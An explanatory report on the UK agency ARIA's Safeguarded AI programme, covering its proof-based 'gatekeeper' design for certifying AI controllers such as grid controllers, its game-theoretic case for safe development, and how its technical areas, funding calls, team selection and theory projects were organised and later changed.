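# The Structure of ARIA's Safeguarded AI Programme and How Its Plan Changed

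## ARIA and the aim of the Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds high-risk research. It began in 2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its original purpose was to show that an AI system could run something important, such as an electricity grid, under a mathematical guarantee about how likely it was to cause harm. ARIA compared this guarantee, on an early programme page, with the assurance people already expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. AI developers in 2024 could offer no similar assurance, because they tested a system on examples and released it if the results were good enough.

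### ARIA and its programme directors

In March 2021, ministers made the case for the agency in the UK Government's policy statement *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2021). They meant ARIA to complement UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public funder of research. ARIA came into being in January 2023. According to targetjobs' careers profile, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)*, the agency is independent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it, and an Act of Parliament grants it a good deal of autonomy.

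Research at ARIA starts with a programme director. According to ARIA's *How we're working*, a new director first defines an "opportunity space", a broad area that few people have explored and that would matter a great deal if it worked out. Within that space, the director designs one or more programmes, each with a narrower objective, and then directs the review, selection and funding of projects. ARIA calls the teams it funds "Creators". ARIA's *How we work* says they can be anyone from a doctoral student to a large company. Creators keep the intellectual property in what they make, but ARIA takes an active part in managing them.

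The programme's director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad" who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter. He set out his opportunity space in *Mathematics for Safe AI* in November 2023 (Dalrymple, 2023). He observed that there was no known technical way to ensure that powerful AI would behave as intended in the real world, and he thought that combining scientific models with mathematical proofs might provide one. Within this space he built Safeguarded AI, which was ARIA's second programme (ARIA, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards*, 2024).

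Nora Ammann helped him to run it as technical specialist from before the launch, and later succeeded him as director. In August 2024 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a winner of the Turing Award, joined as scientific director. He and Dalrymple had already written a position paper together, with others, on what they called "Guaranteed Safe AI". His job, according to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), was to give scientific and strategic advice across the programme, with most attention to its machine-learning and applications work. (ARIA had split the research into three technical areas; the third was tooling.)

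### The gatekeeper

The plan centred on the "gatekeeper", a workflow that lets an AI system act only after it has passed a formal safety check. The programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), lists grid balancing among the jobs that might suit an early demonstration. An AI controller doing this job would decide, minute by minute, how much electricity each power station and battery supplies.

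The grid's engineers first need a world-model, a mathematical description of the part of the world in which the controller will act. It lists everything that can vary, including demand in each region, the output of each station, the load on each line and the charge in each battery, and gives rules for how those quantities change. Some rules involve chances that engineers can estimate, such as the probability of a cloudy afternoon. Others involve uncertainty that nobody can credibly quantify, such as which line a saboteur would cut. Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that could express both. AI systems would draft much of the model from scientific papers and data, and human experts would review every change, much as programmers review each other's code.

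Next comes the specification, a precise statement of what the controller must or must not do. Because there is a world-model, the statement can be about events in the world and need not stop at the controller's outputs. Dalrymple's own example, put into words, reads like this:

*The probability that somebody comes to harm with the AI in control, who would not have come to harm had the AI done nothing, is less than 1 in 10,000.*

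If "doing nothing" on the grid means that nobody balances supply and demand, many households would lose power anyway, so a controller that blacked them out would still meet the specification. The engineers would have to compare the controller with the existing control room instead. A proof cannot catch this kind of wording mistake, which is one reason Dalrymple wanted people to audit the specifications.

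A powerful AI system then produces the controller and a proof certificate, which is evidence that the controller meets the specification when operating in the world the model describes. Such evidence may be extremely hard to find but should be easy to check, and the scheme depends on that difference.

The barrier certificate, one type on Dalrymple's list, illustrates this. In its probabilistic form, it is a formula that assigns a non-negative number to every possible state of the grid. Suppose the number is at least 1 in every blackout state and at most 0.0001 in every permitted starting state, and that under this controller it never rises on average from one moment to the next. Then the chance of ever reaching a blackout is at most 1 in 10,000. Finding the formula might take a superhuman search, but a checker only has to confirm those few properties, regardless of how the AI found the formula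 or whether anyone trusts the AI.

The last component is therefore a small program that checks certificates, simple enough for people to understand and formally verify. If it rejects a certificate, it returns an error or a counterexample, and the AI tries again. If it accepts, the controller can be used. Under Dalrymple's plan, the AI systems that help write the world-model and the specification would stay at roughly human level, because people have to be able to follow and correct their work, but the system that searches for controllers and proofs could be far more capable than any human.

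In the August revision of *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple added weaker certificates as an alternative to full proofs, because he was unsure whether full proofs would be feasible for systems this complex. These certificates record a randomised calculation that is correct only with high probability or in the long run. He also asked for a backup controller, with stronger guarantees but poorer performance, to take over whenever verification of the main controller failed, and for monitoring during operation to detect when the real grid stopped behaving like the model.

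### How this differs from testing

Developers usually judge a model by evaluations, or "evals". They ask it a fixed set of questions, have a person or a program grade a sample of the answers, and estimate how often it misbehaves. Dalrymple objected that while a failure proves there is a problem, a clean record gives very little confidence about questions outside the set. Users can also build a released model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, in far more ways than any test can cover. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, makes the search more inventive, but it is slow and expensive, and people cannot try everything.

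For the grid controller, the equivalent of an eval would be to simulate, say, ten thousand days and count the blackouts. The gatekeeper's requirement is stronger, because the probability of an unsafe course of events must be below a stated limit for *every* starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones. A proof can establish this, which no number of simulated days could do.

The proof covers only the model. If the engineers leave out a way two substations can fail together, the certificate will be valid but the power may still fail. Dalrymple accepted this, calling the audited world-models a "root of trust" for the whole certification. The gatekeeper still depends on human judgement, but people apply it to a written description of a power grid, which engineers can debate line by line, instead of to the inside of a neural network, little of which anyone can read. In 2024 it was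 an open question whether anyone could write such descriptions for important systems at an acceptable cost. Dalrymple reported that most people thought such guarantees were either impossible or too slow and too limited to be worth having.

### From one demonstration to a global agreement

The programme's concrete target was more modest than its overall ambition. Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain where AI operating under a guarantee beat existing practice on performance and robustness, and where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

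Dalrymple also hoped to change the minds of the rivals racing to build advanced AI. He reasoned that they press ahead partly because they see no alternative worth having, and that none of them would choose restraint if it meant waiting for decades and forgoing nearly all the profits. A working demonstration might convince them that there was another path, on which everyone used superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Those systems would eventually be used to help defend humanity against rogue AI, and once the defences were good enough, developers could lift the restriction. Dalrymple thought this path had to take less than 15 years and, in the meantime, yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

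The thesis backs this up with a simplified game between two players. Each chooses either "safe design" or the "mainstream" route. To fill in the game, Dalrymple assumed that:

- the mainstream route ends in an accident that wipes out all value 50% of the time, and safe design 0.6% of the time;
- a player who chooses safe design against a mainstream rival wins the race only 5% of the time;
- whoever loses to a mainstream winner keeps a tenth of the winner's value, provided there is no accident;
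- money loses 5.33% of its worth with each year of delay, a rate he took from US interest rates at the time.

He then supposed that the programme had succeeded, that the restricted period would last 10 years, and that it would yield 16.9% of normal returns. Full returns follow afterwards, so over the long run safe design keeps about 66% of the value of the mainstream route. With a mainstream win and no accident worth 1, a player can expect the following:

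| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the other. If the rival is careful, the payoff is 0.66 for being careful and 0.51 for racing. If the rival races, the payoff for being careful is only 0.08. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt that the others will turn up. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable in such a game. Dalrymple spoke of a global scientific consensus because each side must believe that the safe path exists and that its rival believes it too.

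The figure in the thesis shows how the game changes with two quantities the programme could hope to influence, the length of the restricted period and its yield. Dalrymple placed perceptions in 2024 at 30 years and 3%, where the players are in "deadlock" because even joint restraint is worth less to them than a race. If the restricted period is shorter, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would gain from restraint but each would gain more by cheating. If it is shorter still, the game becomes a stag hunt. A successful programme was supposed to move perceptions to 13 years and 6%, just inside the stag-hunt region. Dalrymple put the reality at 10 years and a higher yield, given as 20% in the written description of the figure and 16.9% in the appendix.

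All of these numbers were modelling assumptions. Dalrymple chose the 50% risk of an accident as the least confident value available, based on a technical argument about how to express ignorance, rather than as a forecast. With a risk below about 34%, his formulas make racing the better choice even against a careful rival, and cooperation stops being stable. The argument depends much more on how long safety would take than on how much profit could be made along the way. A ten-year path would support cooperation even if it earned nothing in the meantime, while a twenty-year path would have to earn nearly a quarter of normal returns.

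The game also has no way for one player to catch the other cheating. The certificates were meant to help with this. In the August revision, Dalrymple said the programme's open-source tools could form the basis of a worldwide system in which rivals check the certificates of each other's AI against rules they have agreed on.

### Timeline, February 2024 to December 2026

- February 2024: Dalrymple published version 1.0 of the programme thesis.
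- April 2024: ARIA launched the programme to the public, and The Next Web (2024) reported on it on the 11th.
- July 2024: Applicants to the first call, for mathematical theory, were due to hear from ARIA on the 10th.
- August 2024: Bengio joined. Dalrymple revised the thesis, and ARIA (2024) invited expressions of interest in the machine-learning award.
- April 2025: Nine applications teams began work in public view, two of them under Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).
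- November 2025: Dalrymple discussed the cancellation of the machine-learning award in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).
- By May 2026: Ammann became programme director and Dalrymple technical adviser. ARIA turned the applications work towards cybersecurity.
- May 2026: Version 2.0 of the thesis appeared, from Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*.
- August 2026: ARIA folded Mathematics for Safe AI into a wider opportunity space, Trust Everything, Everywhere.
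- October 2026: ARIA announced eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million between them. The date, the 29th, comes from ARIA's *All Insights* and the sum from the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. A further round of proposals closed on the 31st, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.
- December 2026: The cybersecurity call remained open on a rolling basis, with the dates of the next review still to come, on the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

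## How the work was divided into technical areas

Dalrymple gave each of the programme's three technical areas an objection to refute. A sceptic whose first objection was refuted could raise the second and, if that failed too, the third.

### Three objections

The tooling area, TA1, faced the objection that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. Dalrymple planned to answer it with a tool that would let non-mathematicians, such as grid engineers and epidemiologists, write models and specifications of their own systems. Models from different fields also had to connect, such as those of an epidemic and the power grid, because a lockdown changes the demand for electricity.

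In the machine-learning area, the imagined sceptic accepts all that but doubts anyone could train an AI system that provably meets such a specification and still competes economically. To refute this, researchers would train a controller for some complex and important system and prove numerical limits on its risk. They would then have to show, at least in simulation, that it performed better and coped better with mishaps than controllers without a proof.

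The applications area addressed the sceptic's last objection, that the economy would adopt mainstream AI even if guaranteed-safe systems existed. No simulation could settle that, so Dalrymple wanted an organisation to run such a system in production. By August 2024, when he invited applications teams to apply, he had softened this requirement a little. Everyday use by a real operator was now a "stretch goal", and he had reworded the objection to say that guaranteed-safe AI would add no economic value beyond mainstream AI. A team could answer that version with good measurements before any customer had committed to anything.

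Dalrymple thought that success in any one area would make the programme worthwhile, and that success in all three would show a viable path to safe and very powerful AI. But the later areas depended on the earlier ones. Researchers need a language for writing certificates before they can certify a controller, and somebody must be able to train a certified controller before a company can sell one. The programme could therefore realistically succeed in tooling alone, in tooling and machine learning, or in all three areas.

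### What each part received and handed on

Dalrymple drew the programme as a stack of blocks, with the mathematical theory at the bottom, then the software that implements it, then the user interfaces and the machine learning, and the applications on top. Teams whose blocks touched had to agree on the format of what passed between them. The tooling area had four subareas in the final version of this plan.

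Theory (TA1.1) came first. In the April 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple explained that most of his thesis depended on whether this work made progress. The applications teams would give the theory teams test problems, graded from simple to complex. The theory teams would produce a single document, about as long as a dissertation and with one lead author, defining the languages in which all the other teams would write world-models, specifications, controllers and proof certificates.

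Dalrymple listed about two dozen kinds of model, and he wanted the language to express many of them, if not all, and to combine models of different kinds into one. They included differential equations, which engineers use to describe the flow of power, Markov chains, which describe random equipment failures, and Petri nets, which describe the steps of a business process as tokens moving between stages. The language also had to represent the internal workings of a neural network with 100 million parameters, because a proof about a controller may depend on how the controller works inside. When a model changed, for example because an engineer added a power line, the old safety proof should need only a small repair.

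Dalrymple wanted the theory teams to supply something closer to a grammar, in which other people could describe a grid or an epidemic, rather than decide what kinds of thing exist in the world. This was because he agreed with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who had argued that the world's complexity is endless and that researchers should build in only the methods for capturing it. In the best case, Dalrymple hoped for a successor to the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970, which led to SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

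The backend teams, TA1.2, would turn the theory document into working software. They also needed a list of requirements from the machine-learning organisation, whose AI would be one of the software's heaviest users. In return, Dalrymple explained in February 2025, they would provide a shared store where people and AI assistants could edit models and track every version. They would also build the proof checker and a way for training programs to send it neural networks with claims about the networks' safety.

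The interface teams, TA1.3, would take requests from almost everyone else in the programme. They would build screens for experts to write and audit models with an AI assistant, inspect a guarantee alongside sample runs, and watch a live system for signs that it has stopped behaving like its model. ARIA planned to judge the teams by their users' reviews.

Work on sociotechnical integration, TA1.4, concerned who decides how much risk is acceptable, and how. It called for economists, lawyers and political scientists. One tool Dalrymple suggested in October 2024 was the societal risk curve, which the nuclear and aviation industries use to limit how often an accident may happen, depending on how many people it would kill. A team that adapted such curves to AI could give them to the people writing specifications. TA1.4 teams might also give the backend and interface teams algorithms for reconciling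 conflicting preferences. They might give the machine-learning organisation decision-making procedures that it could write into its bylaws, and offer to stress-test its governance.

The machine-learning organisation would use all of this to produce AI assistants, proofs and controllers. The applications teams would build these into products and supply the benchmarks for judging the machine learning. The dependencies therefore ran in a loop, from the applications teams' test problems through the theory, software and machine learning, and back to the applications teams.

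### The calendar, and a six-month delay

In the April 2025 call for teams to plan the machine-learning organisation, Dalrymple published the dates that the areas depended on. Dalrymple repeated them unchanged in the June call for the main award. The right-hand column below shows what would happen if the theory teams delivered six months late and everyone else worked at the planned pace.

| Milestone | Planned date | With the theory six months late |
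|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning organisation signs off the requirements for the backend and interfaces | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| ARIA narrows the applications to between two and four | July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Theory teams hand over the full language specification | September 2026 | March 2027 |
| Backend and interface teams finish, and the machine-learning organisation takes over maintenance | August or September 2027 | February or March 2028 |
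| Applications teams deliver products or real pilot deployments, and the programme ends | December 2027 | December 2027 |

The plan gave the software teams 11 or 12 months to implement the specification. If they had received it in March 2027, they would have finished two or three months after the programme closed. To meet their original date, they would have needed to finish in five or six months. Working until December would have given them about nine months, still too few at the planned pace. The applications teams would then have received the software just as their own products were due.

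The original schedule left only three or four months between when the software would be finished and the end of the programme. The applications teams needed that time to move their products onto the finished tools, so even a short delay to the software would have left them less time for this work.

The April 2024 plan's funding also left little room for delay. Money for the second phase of theory ran until September 2026, the month the specification was due, so finishing late would have required an extension. The backend projects, due to start in June 2025 and last 27 months, would have ended around September 2027, and the interface projects had three months more. The machine-learning organisation was due to work from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. If the specification had been six months late, the organisation would have spent 14 of its 24 months, instead of eight, without a finished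 language to teach its AI assistants, and it would have received the software after its grant had ended.

That is close to the worst case, because the teams could do useful work while they waited for each other. The backend teams could build the version control and security features without a finished theory, and their checker had to accept several existing proof formats anyway, including that of Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs for a computer to check. The applications teams would draft their first models by hand and later work with prototypes of the tools. ARIA also planned workshops about once a quarter where teams could agree on what they would pass to each other.

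With these measures, a six-month delay would probably have made the result less general without ruining it. A team could still have demonstrated a controller for part of the grid, using an established modelling method and kind of proof. That would have been useful but would have done little to refute the tooling sceptic, who doubts that a general tool for non-specialists is possible.

Delays of this sort were quite likely. In April 2024 Dalrymple expected to publish the applications call in May, but it came out on 7 August. In that call he expected to choose the teams for the second phase in early 2026, but by the following April the date for narrowing the field was July 2026. Even these administrative dates slipped, and the theory teams' work was harder to schedule because they had to invent something. Dalrymple knew that the timing was a weak point, and in the August 2024 revision of the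 thesis he still listed among his open questions how each subarea could start as soon as possible, perhaps by using a preliminary version of whatever it depended on.

### Three rules for intellectual property

Each area had its own rule about who could see and own the results.

Work in the tooling area had to be open. The February 2025 call required the backend and interface teams to publish their software under both the MIT and Apache 2 permissive licences, so that users could choose either. Other material would carry a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it with attribution. A team that patented an invention had to pledge not to use the patent aggressively. Dalrymple's main reason was that open tools and ideas spread faster. He also had in mind the worldwide system in which rivals would check each other's AI. The rivals would have to trust the checker, and it would be harder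 for them all to use if different owners held private rights over its parts.

Dalrymple wanted the machine learning work kept secret because, if it succeeded, it would make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents. A system that can produce a controller to meet any specification can do the same for a malicious one, and nobody can recall a trained model once it has leaked. The researchers would work in a secure environment, under strict non-disclosure agreements and rules about their devices. He thought they should keep most inventions as trade secrets rather than patent them, because a patent application makes the invention public. The organisation would also need a careful process for reviewing anything it might release. In the 2025 calls, Dalrymple kept the secure environment but let applicants propose how they would handle intellectual property.

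The applications teams could own what they made, including their models and control systems. Dalrymple called this the usual way to treat such work and gave no further reason. Presumably few companies would have worked on a product they could not own. But he asked the teams for a non-commercial licence to their data so that researchers in the other two areas could use it. Teams could also mark information about their customers' needs as confidential to the programme.

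The three rules are compatible because a secret AI can search for the controller and the proof, and anyone can then run the open checker. In a footnote to the thesis, Dalrymple noted that rivals who distrust each other might also use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. The extra computation these required was substantial, though falling.

This division would have caused friction between the areas. An energy company would have owned its controller but might have depended on AI that the machine-learning organisation's board could decline to license. From autumn 2027, an organisation designed to keep secrets would also have been responsible for the programme's open-source code.

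### The revisions of 2024

Dalrymple had invited criticism of the February 2024 thesis, and by August he had made four changes to this structure.

He moved the call for applications from last place to second, straight after theory. People had told him that the programme needed to reduce the risk of building tools with no practical use, and he wanted the applications teams to pass on their requirements sooner. The change was sensible, because a team that models a railway or a hospital by hand soon finds out what a modelling language needs to express, and it would now do so while the language's designers could still make changes.

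The second change was to the machine-learning area, which had four subareas in the original plan. Dalrymple replaced these with four objectives because he expected to make one award to one large research effort and saw no need for formal divisions within it. He removed the subarea on sociotechnical questions from the machine-learning area and added an objective for AI that estimates probabilities from a world-model. Both 2024 versions of the thesis describe most of the machine-learning tasks as separable, but in April 2025 he told applicants that the objectives were interdependent and should not be tackled in isolation or in sequence.

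The sociotechnical work moved to the tooling area and became TA1.4. Dalrymple now regarded it as part of what any successful application would need. He also expected to fund several academic groups with overlapping strengths and have them publish openly, an arrangement much closer to the one for theory than to the one for a single secure laboratory. The move had another advantage, which he did not mention. The processes for deciding whether to release a system had belonged to the same area as the people building it, and outside researchers would now design and test them. The researchers would have had little power, however, because the machine-learning organisation could choose whether to adopt their proposals.

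The last change widened what counts as a guarantee. The original plan called for sound bounds, which are limits that the probability in the world-model definitely does not exceed, like the 1 in 10,000 for blackouts. The revised plan also accepted estimates with asymptotic guarantees, which get closer to the true probability the longer the computer runs, but with an unknown error when it stops. Dalrymple accepted these only in combination with adversarial training, in which the system also searches for the worst case among things that nobody can assign a probability to. He placed estimates with a known margin of error after limited computing between sound bounds and asymptotic guarantees. He made the change because the original wording excluded approaches that he wanted the machine-learning researchers to explore.

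This made the machine-learning goal easier to reach, but reaching it would have shown less. The objection was about AI systems that *provably* satisfy a specification, and a controller backed only by an asymptotic estimate would not refute it. The change also gave the checker more work. To accept a certificate that records a randomised calculation, it has to confirm that the random numbers came from a source anyone can verify, such as a public stream, and that the record of the calculation is valid.

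### Gains and costs of the division

The division let ARIA offer different terms to people who would not all have accepted the same ones. Mathematicians could publish and companies could keep their products, while the most dangerous work was kept private. ARIA could also learn about customers' needs from small pilot projects before it paid for deployable products. Finally, it could remove one area without closing the others, as it did in November 2025, when it gave up investing in specialised AI systems to use the tools and chose to broaden the tools instead.

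This division made each area's success depend on work that its own teams did not control, so a team could do its own work well and still fail because another was late. The software teams were in the hardest position because they had to complete their requirements in May 2026, four months before they would receive the full specification of the language they were implementing. Their go/no-go review, at which ARIA could end a project after its first 12 months, would fall at about the same time. ARIA would therefore have decided whether to continue based on plans for implementing an unfinished language.

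The software teams also depended on a machine-learning organisation that did not yet exist. The August 2024 thesis placed the machine-learning call before the calls for the backend and interfaces, which would have given the software teams a partner from the beginning. But ARIA published the software call first, in February 2025, and the machine-learning calls in April and June. The software teams would start in June 2025, about seven months before the machine-learning organisation opened.

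Relying on the machine-learning organisation was a more serious weakness than the risk of a late theory, because a draft of the language could still be useful, while nothing comparable could stand in for a missing organisation. The machine-learning organisation had to approve the software requirements, supply the AI that would search for proofs, provide the applications teams with assistants and controllers, and maintain the code at the end. The published milestones list nobody else to approve the requirements or maintain the code. Yet in the call that set those milestones, Dalrymple warned that ARIA might fund no machine-learning team if none inspired enough confidence.

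## How research teams were chosen and paid

ARIA chose teams for the technical areas through open competition, issuing six calls for proposals between April 2024 and June 2025. The procedure changed little between calls and left most of the judgement to the programme director, who had also written the plan the proposals had to support.

### From proposal to decision

Mathematicians could apply to join the theory work between 11 April and 28 May 2024. ARIA usually asks applicants for a concept paper of up to three pages, then encourages or discourages a full proposal. Dalrymple skipped the concept paper stage for the theory call and gave applicants longer to write the full proposal. He set no maximum budget per project. He encouraged applicants to spend most of their working time on the project, and discouraged joint bids from groups that were unlikely to work together roughly every week.

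Under ARIA's guide to project review and selection (2024), a member of staff first verifies the applicant's identity, checks for national security risks and conflicts of interest, and rejects proposals that break the format rules. A technical colleague then removes proposals that are out of scope, and the programme director reviews that step. The remaining proposals go to the director and at least three other experts, two of whom must come from outside ARIA. At least one reviewer must be based in the UK and know its research scene.

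The reviewers score each proposal but do not rank the proposals against each other, and none of them can advance or reject an applicant. ARIA describes them as working at arm's length from the director, but this can only apply to the scoring, because the director meets all of them afterwards to discuss every proposal. The director may also ask an applicant further questions.

After this meeting the director drafts what ARIA calls a hypothesis of the best possible portfolio and defends it at a formal selection meeting, where colleagues check whether the review was fair and whether the choices serve the programme's objective. The director can still change the list, and ARIA's chief executive approves the final version. Dalrymple allowed six weeks between the deadline and the decision for the theory call, and four weeks for the software call in 2025.

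A director with a real or apparent conflict of interest over a proposal cannot see it, and another director evaluates it instead. Such conflicts were likely in the theory work, which drew heavily on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, the mathematician John Baez (2025) found it remarkable how many of the UK's applied category theorists had joined the programme. Many of the people best able to judge a theory proposal must therefore have been applicants or their close colleagues.

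For its 2025 machine-learning call, ARIA added an early quality check, in which the director and a technical employee could reject a weak proposal only if they independently agreed to. In one version of its FAQ, ARIA told rejected applicants that it could not give feedback, but in another it promised some, ranging from general themes to individual comments, depending on the stage and the number of applications.

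### The criteria, and what "spiking" means

Reviewers judged every proposal in these calls against the same six headings:

- **Worth shooting for:** the project adds something that the portfolio needs and that no other project supplies, and it could be transformative.
- **Differentiated:** the approach differs from what companies or other funders are already developing.
- **Well defined:** the research is feasible, and the plan has clear tasks, decision points and deliverables.
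- **Responsible:** the applicants have identified the main ethical, legal and regulatory risks and have a workable way to reduce them.
- **Intrinsic motivation:** the team knows the problem deeply and wants to work on it for its own sake.
- **Benefit to the UK:** in the theory call this applied only to applicants from abroad. From August 2024 it applied to everyone, and most teams had to spend more than half of their money and staff time in the UK.

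ARIA expected proposals to "spike" on these criteria, meaning that a proposal could be outstanding on some and weak on others. Reviewers gave each proposal an overall score that was not a sum or an average of its scores on the individual criteria.

ARIA's rules let Dalrymple choose a proposal over one with a higher average score. Suppose reviewers mark two theory proposals out of 5 on each of the first five criteria. One has an original idea for keeping a safety proof valid when the model changes, but a vague work plan, and scores 5, 5, 2, 3 and 5, an average of 4.0. The other is a carefully planned extension of a familiar method and scores 4, 4, 5, 5 and 4, an average of 4.4. If there were money for only one, Dalrymple could still choose the first. That is a reasonable way to fund speculative research, since a director can repair a vague plan during negotiations but can do little about an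 unoriginal idea.

A proposal's place in the portfolio matters as much as its spikes. If Dalrymple had already picked three projects on familiar methods, a fourth would have added little, however well it scored. He might also have needed a merely decent proposal if it was the only one on, say, the mathematics of proof certificates. The first criterion requires comparing proposals, because reviewers cannot know whether a project is unique until they have seen the others.

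The drawback is that much depends on the director's taste. Rejected applicants could compare numbers if an average score decided the outcome, but a judgement about the portfolio is harder to challenge. The director has to justify it only to colleagues inside ARIA.

### Contracts, milestones and reports

Selected teams had to agree a grant with ARIA before they received any money. Dalrymple planned to speak to each successful theory team within ten working days and to have the grant signed within eight weeks. In that time ARIA carried out due diligence, and the two sides settled the activities, milestones and budget. The software teams had a tighter timetable. They were due to hear whether they had been selected on 7 May 2025 and to start in early June, although the eight weeks for signing ran until July.

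ARIA (2024) told applicants that companies doing more mature research and development would sign a research agreement, while universities and individuals would receive grants. This distinction kept ARIA within UK subsidy law. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, ARIA offered to pay up to 100% of a project's costs in the software call, though applicants could strengthen their case by contributing some of their own money. In the official notice for the sociotechnical call, ARIA reserved the option to add money, scope and time to any contract it awarded.

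Milestones depended on the kind of work. A theory team might define success as proving three properties of a mathematical construction by a certain date. Software teams had to draft milestones for each of the nine or ten quarters of their projects, and Dalrymple warned that ARIA could redirect or end a project that missed them. All teams submitted a short quarterly report on their progress and costs, and the software teams also submitted longer reports at a few agreed points.

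### The calls and the awards

The table covers every call before ARIA cancelled the main machine-learning award. Each sum is the most ARIA planned to spend under that call, and actual spending may have been lower.

| Call | Opened | Ceiling | Awards expected | Awards made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, first phase | 11 April 2024 | £3.5m for the first year | 10 to 16 | 22 projects listed |
| Applications, first phase | 7 August 2024 | £5.4m | About 10 | 9 |
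| Sociotechnical work, first phase | 15 October 2024 | £3.4m | 2 to 6 | At least 1 |
| Software and interfaces | 11 February 2025 | £14.2m | 3 to 6 | At least 2 |
| Machine learning (two calls) | 2 April and June 2025 | £18m for the main award | Up to 5 planning grants, then 1 main award | Main award cancelled |

The count of nine applications teams comes from the University of Oxford. The sociotechnical and software figures are minimums based on Longterm Wiki, a grants website. It lists one sociotechnical award, to the Meaning Alignment Institute for work towards better formal models of society. For software and interfaces, it lists an award to the Topos Institute for CatColab, a program for building models together, and one to the University of Michigan for an environment in which people and AI agents write formal models. It gives September 2024 as the date of both software awards, five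 months before the call opened, so at least the dates must be wrong. The CatColab award is consistent with Baez's August 2025 report that Topos had a UK branch funded largely by ARIA and was demonstrating the software to other teams.

The ceilings in the table add up to £44.5 million. Dalrymple also planned second phases, worth an estimated £1.9 million for theory, £1 million for sociotechnical work and either £8.2 million or £8.4 million for applications (he gave both figures in the same call). The total of about £56 million would have left some £3 million of the programme's £59 million for the machine-learning planning grants and anything unforeseen. With almost no reserve, ARIA would have had to cancel other work to fund a new idea.

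More than half of the £59 million was for software and machine learning. Dalrymple thought most of his thesis depended on theory, which would get about £5.4 million over both phases. Theorists cost little to fund, so he could spread that money widely. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, six more than the upper end of his estimate. If the first-year ceiling held, the average award was about £159,000, compared with about £219,000 for 16 projects. ARIA's list doesn't give amounts, so the extra projects could reflect smaller awards or a larger budget.

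### How the theory group was meant to work

Dalrymple asked each team to propose one narrow problem that might plausibly turn out to be critical to the modelling language, rather than the whole language. Applicants had to state what they hoped to prove precisely enough for a proof assistant such as Lean, and to compare two or three ways of proving it. He advised them to give the success criteria and the weaknesses of the alternatives about as much space as their own ideas.

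He also did not expect any team to understand everything on his list of requirements. Mathematicians who model the world had split into clusters that did not know each other's abstractions, which he saw as part of the problem. He hoped that funding people from many clusters and making them meet would start a research community as well as produce a language. He even invited people who make educational maths videos to apply, so that engineers could learn the more obscure ideas.

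The winners included teams at British universities and in Pisa and Tallinn, two independent researchers and at least one company. Their subjects ranged from the logic of changing probabilities to compressed descriptions of neural networks.

A team could change its problem if the original proved intractable or badly posed, provided it discussed the change with Dalrymple and probably with other teams. It could do so regularly at the quarterly meetings. The teams were supposed to spend much of each meeting looking for ways to connect their work and adjusting their definitions to fit.

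Dalrymple planned to judge each team partly on its own criteria and partly on whether other theory teams were using its results, whether it was using theirs, how collaborative its peers found it, and whether anyone outside the programme was excited about its work. Everyone the programme funded would receive a confidential survey on these matters twice a year.

The answers were a rough substitute for the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that is used to divide the worth of a joint result among the people who produced it. Each contributor's share is the average of what they add when they join, calculated across every order in which the contributors could have joined.

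For example, suppose a theory of equipment failures is worth 2 to the programme alone, a method for connecting theories is worth nothing alone, and the two together are worth 10. The connecting method adds 0 if it arrives first and 8 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4. The failure theory adds 2 or 10, so its Shapley value is 6. A funder who judged each project in isolation would give the connecting method no credit, although most of the joint value depends on it.

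The survey could only approximate this. Researchers can tell whether they have used a colleague's theorem, but it is much harder for them to judge how much worse the final language would be without it. Teams could also build on each other's work without getting closer to something a programmer could implement. The people rating each other in the first year also had a conflict of interest, because they expected to compete for a second phase with little more than half the money.

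### Closed and active projects

In August 2026, ARIA's programme page marked 7 of the 22 theory projects as closed and 15 as active, without giving reasons. The closed projects included one at the University of Edinburgh on the representation underlying the whole programme, one at University College London on diagrams for random processes, and one led by Vanessa Kosoy on the theory of learning. The active ones included all the projects in Pisa and Tallinn and those of both independent researchers.

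Some of the "closed" projects may have finished rather than failed, since first-phase grants were due to end in September 2025 anyway. Dalrymple had planned an open competition for the second phase, with new applicants as well as existing teams, but ARIA's archive of calls contains only one theory call. The 15 active teams therefore probably continued by extension or direct invitation.

The labels are also a poor guide to who was still contributing to the joint language. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a November post on his blog Azimuth, Baez reported that Dalrymple had changed the plan and cut all but a few of the theory teams off from the main project, leaving them free to work on whatever they liked. Baez named Jade Master among those still working on the main project, where she was to build a system of Petri nets as an example. Yet ARIA later marked the project that Master co-led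 as closed. If Baez was right, most of the active teams were no longer part of the main project, while some closed teams had members who were central to it.

Baez had spoken to several participants but apologised for any mistakes. His account is nevertheless more specific about the reorganisation than ARIA's page.

### What participants and observers thought

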